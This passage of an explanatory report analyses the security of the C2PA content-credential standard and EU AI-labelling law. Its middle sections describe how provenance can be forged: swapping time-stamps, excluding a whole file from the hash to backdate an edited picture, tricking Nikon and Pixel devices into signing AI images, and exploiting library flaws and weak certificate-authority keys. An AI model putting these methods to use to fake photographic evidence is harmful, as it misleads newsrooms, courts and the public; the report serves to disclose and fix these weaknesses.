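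Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Since May 2026, Canon has run a service that handles in-camera signing, certificates, time-stamps and verification, according to the photography blog PhotoWorkout. This is convenient for a newsroom, but it means relying on one company at every step. Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* explains that they need a licence and a compatible Alpha or Cinema Line camera. The service covers JPEG and raw still images but not video.

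A statement that a camera "supports C2PA" describes only its file format, so a reader can't tell from it whether the maker has passed the programme, which list the certificate is on or which assurance level it has. The same caution applies to C2PA's February 2026 count, on its *News* page, of more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, which may include organisations that only display credentials or that sign with older certificates.

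Several kinds of signer remain outside the programme. Products that joined the interim list can keep using their certificates until they expire. A newsroom can sign with a certificate that only the IPTC list recognises. Developers can use the test certificate that comes with C2PA's own software, and anyone can make their own certificate.

### Why two validators can disagree

The same file can therefore get different results on different websites. The table applies when the signature and hashes are correct and each certificate's authority is on no other list.

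| Certificate | Validator with the official list only | Validator with the official and interim lists | Validator with the official and IPTC lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a conforming phone | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| From an editing program on the interim list | Unknown signer | Trusted under the older model | Unknown signer |
| From a publisher on the IPTC list | Unknown signer | Unknown signer | Trusted |
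| Home-made | Unknown signer | Unknown signer | Unknown signer |

The validators in each row return the same results for the picture and the record, and differ only in which signers they recognise. A user who gets two different answers should therefore check the reason for each. "Unknown signer" is a reason to check who issued the certificate, whereas a hash mismatch means that the file and its record do not currently match.

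Two validators can disagree about the same unaltered file if their lists of trusted time-stamp authorities differ. Suppose the signer's certificate has expired and only one validator recognises the authority that supplied the time-stamp. That validator checks the certificate against the date in the time-stamp and accepts the signature. The other ignores the time-stamp, checks the certificate against today's date and reports `claimSignature.outsideValidity`.

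Validators can also differ because one checks for revocations and another doesn't, or because one has a bug. *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (TheDropTimes, November 2026) reports on an update to a C2PA module for Drupal, a system for running websites. The update fixed several flaws that could make the module miss a problem and give a signed file the wrong verdict, but important limitations remained.

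## Security analyses of the C2PA specification

A bug like those in the Drupal module affects one program, and its developers can fix it, but a flaw in the specification affects every program that follows it correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues looked for such flaws in the full study behind their summary, which they released in April 2026 and revised in June. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, version 0.1 of the conformance programme and several validators. In the summary they extend their conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

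Most of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Neal Krawetz runs a photo forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency. The group expected to find problems. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, a page that sets out the project's plans, already describes the specification as vulnerable. But readers can check most of the findings against C2PA's published text, and the group had earlier modelled other protocols, including TLS, which protects web connections.

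### Two claimed goals and three added ones

Golaszewski and colleagues find only two security goals in C2PA's specification. They add three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Source | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect tampering with the manifest |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range |
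| Time-stamp agreement | Added | The claim generator and the validator have the same time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | Added | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict |
| Strong file integrity | Added | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata |

The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. This sounds harsher than the announcement of a February 2026 talk, in which Golaszewski and colleagues credited C2PA with making its assertions tamper-evident. The difference depends on whether the attacker has the signer's private key. An attacker without the key cannot change a signed assertion unnoticed, but one who has stolen it can sign anything, and a validator that doesn't check for revoked certificates will accept it. The researchers therefore count the revocation rules as a failure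 of all five goals. The three added goals also fail when no key has been stolen.

### Replacing a time-stamp

The formal part of the study uses a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA) to search for attacks on the exchange between a claim generator, a time-stamp authority and a validator. Programs of this type assume an attacker who can read, delete and replace any message but cannot break the cryptography. CPSA starts from what one party has seen, such as a manifest a validator has accepted, and works out every essentially different sequence of events that could have led to it. If the other party had the same value in every sequence, the two agree on that value. A sequence in which the values differ is a possible attack.

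Strong agreement held in the models for the assertions, because only the holder of the private key can produce the signature *s* that protects them, but it did not hold for the time-stamp. The time-stamping authority signs a hash of *s* together with the time, but it doesn't check who sent the hash, and anyone with the file can compute it. The resulting time-stamp goes into what C2PA calls an unprotected header, which the signature does not cover, and nothing in the signed data refers to it.

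An attack could go like this:

1. A camera signs a photograph of a protest on 3 November and obtains a time-stamp with that date.
2. An attacker downloads the photograph, hashes its signature and sends the hash to a recognised authority on 20 November.
3. The authority returns a genuine time-stamp with the new date.
4. The attacker deletes the old time-stamp and inserts the new one.

The photograph passes every check if the camera's certificate was still valid on 20 November. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp of a real image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site showed the changed date without warning that it might not be the original.

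The researchers describe this as forging a time-stamp, but "replacing" is more accurate. An honest authority will not supply a past date, so the attacker can only make the date later. The new time-stamp is also true, since the signature did exist by 20 November, but the viewer loses the stronger evidence that it existed by 3 November. The police could then suggest that somebody fabricated the picture a week after the protest. If an original copy turns up, its earlier time-stamp settles the matter, because a signature that existed on 3 November also existed on 20 November.

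The attacker can also make a genuine photograph fail validation by replacing its time-stamp with one issued after the certificate expired. This attack is harder once another program has used the photograph as an ingredient. The later manifest contains a hash of the old signature box, including its time-stamp, so a box with a new time-stamp would not match the hash.

A time-stamp that covers the signature cannot exist before the signature does, so the claim generator cannot include it in the data it signs. C2PA also leaves the time-stamp out of the signed data so that other programs can add one later if the signing device was offline.

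Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting time-stamps into signed assertions. A camera could, for example, first obtain a time-stamp *t*₁ for the picture's hash, put it into an assertion and then sign the claim. With an ordinary time-stamp *t*₂ on the signature, this would give

*t*₁ ≤ signature made ≤ *t*₂.

An attacker could still replace *t*₂ but not *t*₁. The camera would need either a connection before it signs or a clock that others trust. Google chose a trusted clock for the Pixel 10.

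### Files that stop validating

A manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They note that US rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months, and that some financial records must be kept for 25 months.

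The C2PA specification describes an example camera whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", a claim already made in version 2.2. The claim is true only if the manifest has a trusted time-stamp, which C2PA recommends but does not require.

An archive can prevent the problem by adding a time-stamp to a file before the certificate expires; a later one would not help. Since version 2.2, programs have been able to add a time-stamp to an existing file in an update manifest. An election office could do this when it receives a file.

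### Optional revocation checks

A signer can staple the certificate authority's response about a certificate's status to the manifest. This helps honest signers show that their certificates had not been revoked, but someone using a stolen signing key has no reason to staple a response showing a revocation. To catch the thief, the validator has to query the authority itself. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification requires validators to attempt to discover a certificate's status, but then makes the online query optional if the file contains no usable response.

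About half a year after Nikon revoked the certificate, the researchers tested two conforming validators on an AI image that a Nikon camera had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool reported that the signature was valid, Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

C2PA made the query optional to protect viewers' privacy. A query reveals more about the file somebody is examining when fewer files share its certificate. If a company signs a million pictures with one certificate, an observer learns little. But some devices protect the photographer by using a new certificate for every photograph, so a query about one of those certificates points to the single picture the viewer is examining.

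Golaszewski and colleagues prefer certificate revocation lists (CRLs). A validator downloads an authority's complete list of revoked certificates and searches it locally, so the authority doesn't learn which certificate the user is checking. C2PA forbids claim generators from using CRLs because downloading whole lists takes time and a list could be too large to embed in a file.

Certificate revocation lists (CRLs) are practical for companies that use a few certificates and much less so for devices that use one per picture. Each entry takes up roughly 40 bytes, so a list of 10,000 revoked certificates would be about 400 kilobytes, which a validator could easily download once a day. If a phone has a separate certificate for each of its 5,000 photographs, revoking them all adds 5,000 entries. A list of ten million entries would be about 400 megabytes.

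The privacy argument against revocation queries is weak for validators that run on a website. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports the UMBC team's finding that such sites receive the full file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. If the site sent the revocation query from its own server, the certificate authority would see the site's IP address, not the user's, and the site would receive no new information.

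### Conflicting verdicts

Some validators disagree because they use different trust lists. The researchers' consistency goal doesn't cover those cases, since it applies only to validators with the same lists and the same version of the specification. The two tools in the Nikon test may have used different lists, so the test doesn't establish whether validators meet this goal.

Version 2.3 makes the revocation query optional, so two validators can both follow the specification correctly and disagree about the same file. If a thief signs a file with a revoked certificate, one validator may query the certificate authority and reject the file while another skips the query and accepts it.

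Golaszewski and colleagues criticise C2PA for letting validators ignore malformed fields and for omitting the version number from version 2.2 claims. A validator has to support only one version of the specification and may skip anything it doesn't recognise. For example, a validator built for version 2.3 can ignore the AI disclosure assertion from version 2.4, so it might show nothing about the model, while another validator displays the model's name. The researchers found that users could receive conflicting answers about whether an image was AI-generated.

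They also blame the conformance programme, because it set no security requirements for validators and nobody examined the source code or tested how the products worked.

### Changing a photograph's location

An exclusion range is a part of the file that the hard binding does not cover. Golaszewski and colleagues took a picture with Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stored the location data in an exclusion range. They then replaced the coordinates with false ones. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

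This does not violate C2PA's rules. The goal of weak file integrity applies only to bytes outside the exclusion range, and C2PA does not attribute ordinary Exif data to the signer. But someone who sees a location on a verification page will probably assume that the software has verified it. The validator could prevent this by hiding unsigned data or clearly marking it as unsigned.

Excluding the location from the signed data lets a photographer remove it later without breaking the signature, which can matter if the picture shows somebody's home. However, it also lets anyone change the location. The researchers propose additional signatures as a better way to allow removal. C2PA's own redaction feature also lets someone delete a location that the camera has put into a metadata assertion, but not replace the coordinates unnoticed.

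### Changing the whole picture

The gap can span the entire file. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) published a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers of 28 August 2026 and a trusted time-stamp from hours before the draw.

Before the draw, Buchanan had photographed a real ticket with other numbers. He then signed a manifest with this hard binding, shown here without its less important fields:

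```
"c2pa.hash.data": {
  "exclusions": [ { "start": 0, "length": 3995383 } ],
  "alg": "sha256",
  "hash": "47DEQpj8HBSa+/TImW+5JCeuQeRkm5NMpJWZG3hSuFU="
}
```

The file is 3,995,383 bytes long, so the exclusion range covers all of it. The hash normally leaves out little more than the manifest store. Here nothing remains to be hashed, and the result is

*h* = H(empty string).

Buchanan obtained a genuine time-stamp for the signature, waited for the draw and edited the winning numbers into the picture. A validator that hashes the edited file again excludes all 3,995,383 bytes, gets the hash of an empty string, which is the same for every file, and reports a match. The only constraint is that the edited file must not extend past the excluded range, because any bytes beyond it would be hashed.

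For comparison, the Content Authenticity Initiative's example for developers has an exclusion range of 51,179 bytes, which would be about 1.3% of a file the size of Buchanan's.

The time-stamp authority made no mistake, but the time-stamp proves only that Buchanan's signature existed before the draw, because the signature does not depend on the picture. The replacement attack gives an old picture a later date, while Buchanan's method does the opposite, giving a new picture an earlier date.

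Krawetz had already warned in June 2025 that people could alter excluded bytes without detection. Buchanan extended this by having the signer create the gap on purpose. This requires being able to sign as a recognised product, which he had demonstrated with Google's camera app in an earlier article.

None of the verification tools he could find flagged anything unusual as of 2 October 2026. Even a tool that reports the extra exclusion can mark the file as valid under version 2.3.

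### Why C2PA cannot simply ban exclusions

Buchanan first meant to recommend removing exclusions from the specification, but changed his mind because some formats, such as PNG with its checksums, need them.

An alternative would be to list the bytes that the hash includes instead of those it leaves out. In a discussion of the specification, the user jayaddison quotes C2PA's explanation for rejecting this, which is that attackers could add content outside the listed ranges and change what people see without changing the hash. An exclusion list protects against outsiders because the hash automatically covers anything they add, but it doesn't protect against a signer who excludes everything.

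Validators could easily reject a manifest that excludes the entire file from the hash, but limiting the size of exclusions would not solve the problem, because a few bytes can determine what a picture shows. A JPEG can contain comments, which viewing programs skip. Each comment starts with a two-byte length that indicates how far to skip. A signer can put two pictures into a file and arrange the comments so that one of these lengths determines which picture appears. If the hash leaves out just those two bytes, the signer can switch pictures after signing. Buchanan refers to existing demonstrations of such files, built to attack the obsolete hash function MD5.

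He therefore proposes a specific rule for each file format. C2PA would list the parts that a manifest may exclude, and validators would have to enforce the list. If *E* is the set of bytes that a manifest excludes and *P* the set that the format's rule permits, a validator would accept the hard binding only if

*E* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that every excluded byte is a permitted one. For PNG, *P* could consist of the manifest's chunk, including its checksum. Leaving out the checksum is harmless because a validator can recompute it. Buchanan's lottery ticket would fail, since its *E* also contains the picture.

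The rule would take work to implement because validators would have to understand the structure of every supported format. C2PA would also have to decide whether *P* includes Exif data. Including it would still let people change a photograph's location unnoticed, but leaving it out would make existing files that exclude their location data fail validation unless validators made an exception for them.

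### What C2PA has changed

In its announcement of version 2.3, C2PA promises stronger validation and tamper detection. Several changes correspond to the researchers' complaints, but none fully resolves the problem.

| Problem | Rules in version 2.3 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable time-stamps | A manifest may contain only one time-stamp, whereas earlier versions allowed several | The signature still does not cover it |
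| Optional revocation checks | C2PA clarified how validators handle the authority's answers | Validators may still skip the online query |
| Conflicting verdicts | A claim can state which version of the specification it follows | This is optional, and validators may ignore it |
| Unprotected metadata | Claim generators should include Exif data in the hash where possible and copy values they can vouch for into an assertion | The advice is not binding |
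| Expiring files | C2PA encourages claim generators to obtain time-stamps | Time-stamps are still optional |

C2PA advised claim generators to protect metadata, but it also added exclusion ranges to the hard binding that works with named parts of a file, to make that binding more flexible.

Google's changes are harder to assess. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the first Pixel 10 software followed the specification but left important metadata, such as Exif data, out of its claims. They say Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro. But the picture whose location they altered was taken with the same model, so Google either made the changes after that picture was taken or did not extend them to location data.

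According to the researchers, version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They and Buchanan published before version 2.5 appeared on 9 October 2026, so their work does not show whether that version solves the remaining problems. That would depend mostly on whether validators must reject manifests that exclude picture data, whether they must check for revocation, and whether the signed data refers to the time-stamp.

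Under version 2.3, validators should continue to read outdated structures, and a claim does not have to state its version. If this is still the case, a forger could get around even a good new rule by writing a manifest according to the old rules. To prevent this, C2PA would have to make validators either apply the new checks to old manifests or reject those manifests, and some genuine files would then fail.

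### From a possible attack to a real-world risk

Formal analysis can show that an attack is possible under stated assumptions, and the researchers then confirmed this one by altering the time-stamp of an actual image. The analysis does not estimate how often anyone will attempt the attack. C2PA's security considerations list threats and countermeasures, but they also don't assess how likely the threats are.

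When analysis of a model finds no attack, the result applies only to what the model includes. A model that treats a picture as a single hashed item would miss Buchanan's method, which depends on the bytes that are hashed. Even when the signer and validator agree, the signer's statements may be false.

The findings on revocation, inconsistent validators and location data came from reading the specification and testing selected files. The researchers chose examples that would reveal problems, so their results do not show what proportion of C2PA files or validators is affected.

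The attacks also differ in what they require. Anyone who has a file can replace its time-stamp or change an excluded location. Exploiting a revoked certificate requires the stolen key, and Buchanan's method requires a way to sign as a recognised product. Replacing a time-stamp is the easiest attack, but it mainly weakens evidence that an attacker could also destroy by deleting the manifest. Buchanan's method takes more skill and can create convincing false evidence, such as a drawing that seems to prove an inventor had an idea before a competitor.

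## Forgeries made with real cameras, phones and software

Buchanan needed a signature from a recognised product for his lottery ticket picture. He got Google's Pixel Camera app to sign the picture, which the app had not taken, without stealing its private key or breaking any cryptography. A year earlier, a photographer had similarly got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

### The Nikon Z6 III

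Nikon (2025) announced firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. The update introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which put C2PA certificates on customers' cameras. Within a week, Adam Horshack, a photographer and programmer, had found a way to bypass it.

The weakness was in the Z6 III's multiple-exposure feature, which blends several shots into one JPEG inside the camera. The first shot can be a raw file (the sensor's data before it is turned into a finished picture) already on the memory card. The camera signed the blended picture without establishing where the stored file had come from.

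For his first demonstration, Horshack used a file from a second Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate. The file was a photograph of a screenshot, so a sceptic could have objected that any camera can photograph a screen. A few weeks later, he answered that objection by putting an AI image directly into the raw data. His camera signed a Google Gemini picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online validator accepted it. The picture came out in two tones because Horshack had not yet written a proper colour conversion, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

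A camera maker could handle blended pictures safely by having the camera sign a blend only if it can verify every source. Alternatively, the camera could list the stored file as an ingredient without a manifest, and a validator would then report that the file's origin is unknown.

Nikon reacted quickly, but in stages that are easy to confuse:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Nikon releases the firmware |
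| 3 September | Horshack's report appears in the press |
| 4 September | Nikon confirms a problem |
| By 5 September | Nikon suspends the service |
| About 19 September | Nikon tells customers that it will invalidate all the certificates |

According to its email to customers, Nikon confirmed the vulnerability on 4 September. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) published Horshack's findings the day before, and its *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the suspension notice on 5 September. The date of the later email is approximate because PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on Monday 22 September, says only that Nikon sent it late the previous week.

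The suspension stopped new customers from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign photos. A camera lost its certificate when its owner next synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service, which a forger had no reason to do.

Invalidating the certificates also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Time-stamps can preserve trust in pictures signed before a key was stolen, but they didn't help here because the flaw had been in the firmware since its release. A genuine photograph and a forged one, both from 28 August, would have had equally valid signatures.

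Even then, many validators still accepted the forgeries. PetaPixel reported that the standard C2PA software could check whether a certificate had been revoked but did not do so by default. When Horshack switched the check on, his forged images failed validation. He also showed that other checking sites still accepted them, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one common validation tool to turn the check on by default. Half a year later, the UMBC researchers found two conforming validators that still did not report the revocation.

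### A Pixel phone that signs anything

Google's phones keep their signing keys in a separate security chip, and no program on the phone can copy a key out of it. But the chip can't check what the camera sensor captured, and it signs whatever record the phone's software sends it. Whoever controls the operating system can therefore impersonate the camera app and send the chip any record, including one for a picture the camera never took.

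Google tries to keep forgers from getting a certificate. Before its servers issue one, the phone must send signed evidence of its condition, a procedure called attestation. The evidence shows whether the software that starts the phone is locked, whether the operating system carries the manufacturer's own keys, and which security update is installed. The usual way to take full control of an Android phone is to unlock its startup software. Attestation reveals this, and Google then refuses the certificate.

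Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, points out that an attacker can also take control by exploiting a flaw while the phone is running. The startup software stays locked, the manufacturer's keys stay in place and the latest update remains installed. All the evidence is still correct, so Google's servers issue certificates to a phone that the attacker controls.

Buchanan first used a hardware attack, in which cheap equipment causes errors in the phone's memory. By the time he published, on 25 August 2026, the equipment was no longer necessary because other people had released software that took control of fully updated Pixel phones through a flaw Google had not yet patched.

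He presented an AI-generated image that the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also presented a video that no camera had recorded. YouTube, which Google owns, labelled it "captured with a camera" based on its credentials.

Google appears to have removed the YouTube notice the same day. Buchanan presumed that somebody had removed it by hand, and he replaced the link in his article with one to another video. Removing the notice did not stop a compromised phone from signing other videos. Buchanan wrote that he had reported the underlying problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publication.

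Google would find it harder than Nikon to revoke every certificate. Nikon's service was about a week old when the company suspended it, but Pixel 10 phones had been signing every photograph for about a year, so a general revocation would have discredited very many genuine pictures. Google could revoke only the certificates of particular forgeries, but it would first have to identify them, and many validators would not detect the revocation.

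Buchanan chose Pixel Camera because it has the conformance programme's highest assurance level, which makes his result more significant than a forgery with a minor app. However, he says he tested the software route on the Pixel 8a and 9a, whereas Lynch and Hanna announced the rating together with the Pixel 10. He also wrote in his October article that he had not evaluated the Pixel 10's trusted clock.

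Buchanan concludes more broadly that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. Google can fix each software flaw once it learns of it and require phones to install the update before they receive new certificates. But phones remain vulnerable during the weeks when a flaw is public and unpatched, and they remain vulnerable for longer to governments and phone-forensics companies, which collect flaws and keep them secret. He regards these groups as the last ones who should be able to forge photographs.

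A manufacturer can sometimes block a particular hardware attack with a software update, even on phones it has already sold. Buchanan's method initially worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone, but stopped working after a security update switched on an additional protection. The method continued to work on Pixels. Buchanan accepts that such defences are possible in theory but doubts that they will suffice in practice.

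The skill required also limits forgery less than it seems. Most people will never try to take control of their phone's operating system, but one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of others, for example through a website.

### Photographing a screen

The simplest way to get a false picture signed is to display an AI image on a good monitor in a dark room and photograph it with a camera that signs its photos. This requires no flaw in the camera or its software, and the camera's record is correct in every detail.

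Forgers' ability to photograph a screen also limits what better hardware can achieve. Before Apple's announcement, Buchanan expected that a company that designs both the phone and its software would be harder to attack in the way he had attacked Google. Forgers might then turn to photographing screens as the easiest method. Gregory reports that Apple promises its new feature will show what the sensor recorded, but a sensor pointed at a monitor records whatever image the monitor displays.

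YouTube acknowledges the problem in its help pages, which call it "air-gapping". The company expects camera makers to keep developing ways to detect air-gapping and warns that these may vary in quality.

Sony's answer is to record depth. All the points on a flat monitor lie in one plane, while a street or a face has parts at many different distances. If a camera can estimate the distance *z* for each position (*x*, *y*) in the picture, software can look for the plane

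*z* = *ax* + *by* + *c*

that fits these distances best. For a monitor, the remaining differences will be tiny, even if the photographer holds the camera at an angle. For a person standing in front of a house, they may amount to several metres. This is the general principle of such checks and not necessarily Sony's exact method.

A missing confirmation of depth is poor evidence of forgery, because a genuine photograph may show something flat, such as a painting, a document or a poster on a wall. A distant mountain range may also look flat, because small measurement errors grow with distance. A confirmation of depth shows only that something three-dimensional was in front of the lens, which might be a model or a mask.

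The check also covers few pictures so far. Photographers need a licence that costs $24.99 a year. They then upload a picture to Sony's service, which issues a report with a shareable link. They can choose much of what the report shows, but some items are compulsory. Sony's free plan allows one report a month after an introductory allowance, and another plan allows 30 a month for $7.99. The service may suit a photographer defending a prize-winning picture, but it does little to help a viewer who finds a stranger's photograph without a report. As of December 2026 it also does not cover video, the format Buchanan used to obtain his YouTube notice.

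### Flaws in the shared signing library

Many C2PA products write and check manifests with open-source libraries that Adobe maintains under the Content Authenticity Initiative. Sharing code spares each developer from implementing a long specification, but a flaw in a library can affect all the products that include it.

Security researchers register such flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database lists more than 100 that Adobe disclosed in its C2PA components within a six-month period in 2026. Some let attackers bypass signature verification, read or write files on the user's computer, or crash the program.

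The number includes only flaws that somebody found and reported, so it rises when people search harder, and a neglected library might have a shorter list but more undiscovered flaws. Since 11 August 2026, Adobe may also give a single identifier to several flaws of the same type and severity if its own staff found them, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

For forgery, the type of flaw matters more than the total. Many of the entries concern denial of service, in which a malicious file makes the program crash or stop responding. This is a nuisance for a website that checks uploads, but it does not make a false picture look genuine. A flaw in certificate validation, which became public on 11 August, is more relevant. A validator with this type of flaw may accept a certificate it should reject, so a forger might not need a recognised product at all. In this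 case an attacker also had to get the victim to open a malicious web address or use a compromised page, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437*, an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The official severity scores are a poor guide to this danger because they measure a flaw's technical effect on the affected software, not its effect on the many people who might see a false picture with a valid credential. The certificate flaw scored 5.5 out of 10, while Adobe rated a flaw that lets an attacker exhaust a program's resources "critical", with a score of 7.5.

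Some flaws also endanger the person who checks a file. Adobe's security bulletin *Security updates available for Content Credentials SDK* (14 July 2026) lists arbitrary code execution among the possible consequences, meaning that attackers could run their own program on someone else's computer. Newsroom verification desks open files from strangers every day, and they have the most reason to check the suspicious ones.

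Developers can fix library flaws more completely than they can undo the Nikon or Pixel forgeries. After an update, a validator that wrongly accepted a certificate will reject it, whereas a picture signed by a genuine camera will still have a correct signature. But every developer has to install the new version and pass it on to users. An early bulletin in 2026 recommended version 0.80.1 of the main library. By 14 July, Adobe listed all versions up to 0.84.0 as affected, and a further Adobe bulletin extended the affected range to 0.89.0 and recommended 0.90.11. A company that updated promptly after the first bulletin would have been exposed again within months.

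### Weak keys at a certificate authority

A forger with a certificate authority's private key could issue certificates for cameras that do not exist, and so would not need to deceive a real one. An incident outside C2PA shows how a forger could get such a key. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight keys of eMudhra, a commercial certificate authority, were compromised. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, confirmed that each private key was a number below 256, and that one of them was 4.

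In the system that eMudhra used, the public key is *Q* = *d* × *G*, where *d* is the private key and *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. Finding *d* from *Q* is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number. But eMudhra's private keys were no larger than 255, so anyone could find them by trying 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on. The certificates still passed every structural check.

Six of the keys were for issuing website certificates and two for issuing certificates to software developers, so the incident does not show that anyone could forge Content Credentials. It is relevant to C2PA because the official trust list consists entirely of certificate authorities. If one of them had a key like these, validators would accept any signer a forger invented until somebody removed the authority from the list.

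### Forged credentials in circulation

The pug, the false Pixel photograph and the YouTube video were all made public by their creators, who openly explained that they were forgeries. PetaPixel and Buchanan were reporting demonstrations rather than deceptions found in circulation. Adobe wrote that it was not aware of anyone exploiting the library flaws described in its July bulletin. The demonstrations prove that forgery was possible with particular products at particular times, but they provide no estimate of how often it happens.

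The lack of reported deceptions is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a successful forgery produces the same result in a validator as a genuine photograph. Buchanan's video attracted attention because he announced it. Exposing an unannounced forgery would require other evidence, such as a witness, the original AI image or a second picture of the same scene.

A low overall rate of forgery could also be misleading, because forgers don't choose their subjects at random. Suppose that cameras and phones sign ten million photographs in a week, and that ten of them are forgeries. A randomly chosen signed photograph is then 99.9999% likely to be genuine. But if 40 of the signed photographs become important news and five of those are forgeries, one in eight of the important news photographs is false.

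Most forgers currently have little reason to forge credentials. Genuine photographs usually lack them, so an AI image without them does not stand out. This would change if news agencies, insurers or courts began to require a camera's signature, because a forged signature would then be worth paying for.

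## What the law requires

Legislators have so far paid more attention to marking AI content than to authenticating photographs. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI labels on social media, lists the European Union, China and California among the places where the law now requires marking. All three require AI services to put a machine-readable mark in the media they generate. Their rules differ more on what a social media platform must do with that mark after someone uploads the file.

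### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has set rules for marking AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must ensure that synthetic images, video, audio and text carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written texts that inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

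The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The mark can be much simpler than a C2PA manifest. It has to show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but the Commission does not expect providers to record the file's full history. The Commission also advises against processing information about the content's creator for this purpose.

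Ordinary editing needs no mark. The Commission's examples include minor cropping, colour correction, red-eye removal and format conversion. Adding, removing or replacing people or objects needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. An AI tool that erases a paper cup from a pavement might therefore be exempt, but one that erases a police officer would not be.

Article 50 also applies to open-source AI systems. Someone who publishes only an open-source model, without a finished system around it, has no duty under the article, but the Commission encourages such developers to build marking into their models.

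Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add marks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a question-and-answer page, reads as if the extra time also covered deployers' visible labels, but the guidelines limit it to providers' marking and detection duties. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August.

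Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Whether C2PA metadata is enough

Article 50 requires marking solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness is the difficult requirement for C2PA, because the European Commission takes it to cover common alterations and deliberate attacks, and a screenshot removes the manifest.

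The guidelines allow a provider to use a single technique if that technique meets all four requirements. But they accept metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system, whose output cannot leave the product as a web image generator's can.

A code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 June 2026, gives more specific instructions. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must follow the measures worded with "will". Slaughter and May, a law firm, explains that "encouraged" indicates a recommendation and "may" indicates an option.

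For most content, signatories have to apply two layers:

1. **Signed metadata.** It records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a digital signature and, where the system has access to the time, a time-stamp.
2. **An imperceptible watermark.** It serves as a backup when the metadata is lost.

For ordinary images, video or audio, C2PA metadata alone does not satisfy the EU's Code of Practice. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) lists two exceptions where one layer of marking is enough: free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and AI systems inside closed physical products.

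The code does not name C2PA. IPTC (2026) argues that no other technology meets the description of the first layer, but IPTC is not neutral, since it runs a list of publishers for C2PA validators. The code may also go slightly further than C2PA, which only recommends time-stamps. The code does not specify whether a date written by the signer would be enough.

The two layers resemble the combination that Young and colleagues recommend, except that the watermark need not link to a stored manifest. The code makes fingerprinting and logging optional, so a signatory can comply even if its watermark shows only that AI was involved. After a screenshot, a viewer would still learn that, but not how someone made or edited the picture.

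Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. At present, somebody with an image of unknown origin may have to try every company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt either a common standard for routing queries to the right detector or a public "signpost" in the content that identifies that detector. A screenshot would remove a signpost stored only in the metadata, and this is when the viewer most needs the watermark.

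Free detectors also make oracle attacks on watermarks easier. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, though DLA Piper attributes this to text watermarks being less reliable, particularly in short passages, rather than to the risk of such attacks.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 that signed the part for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A provider that does not sign can still use C2PA alone and try to show that this meets the law. The Commission expects non-signatories to compare their measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

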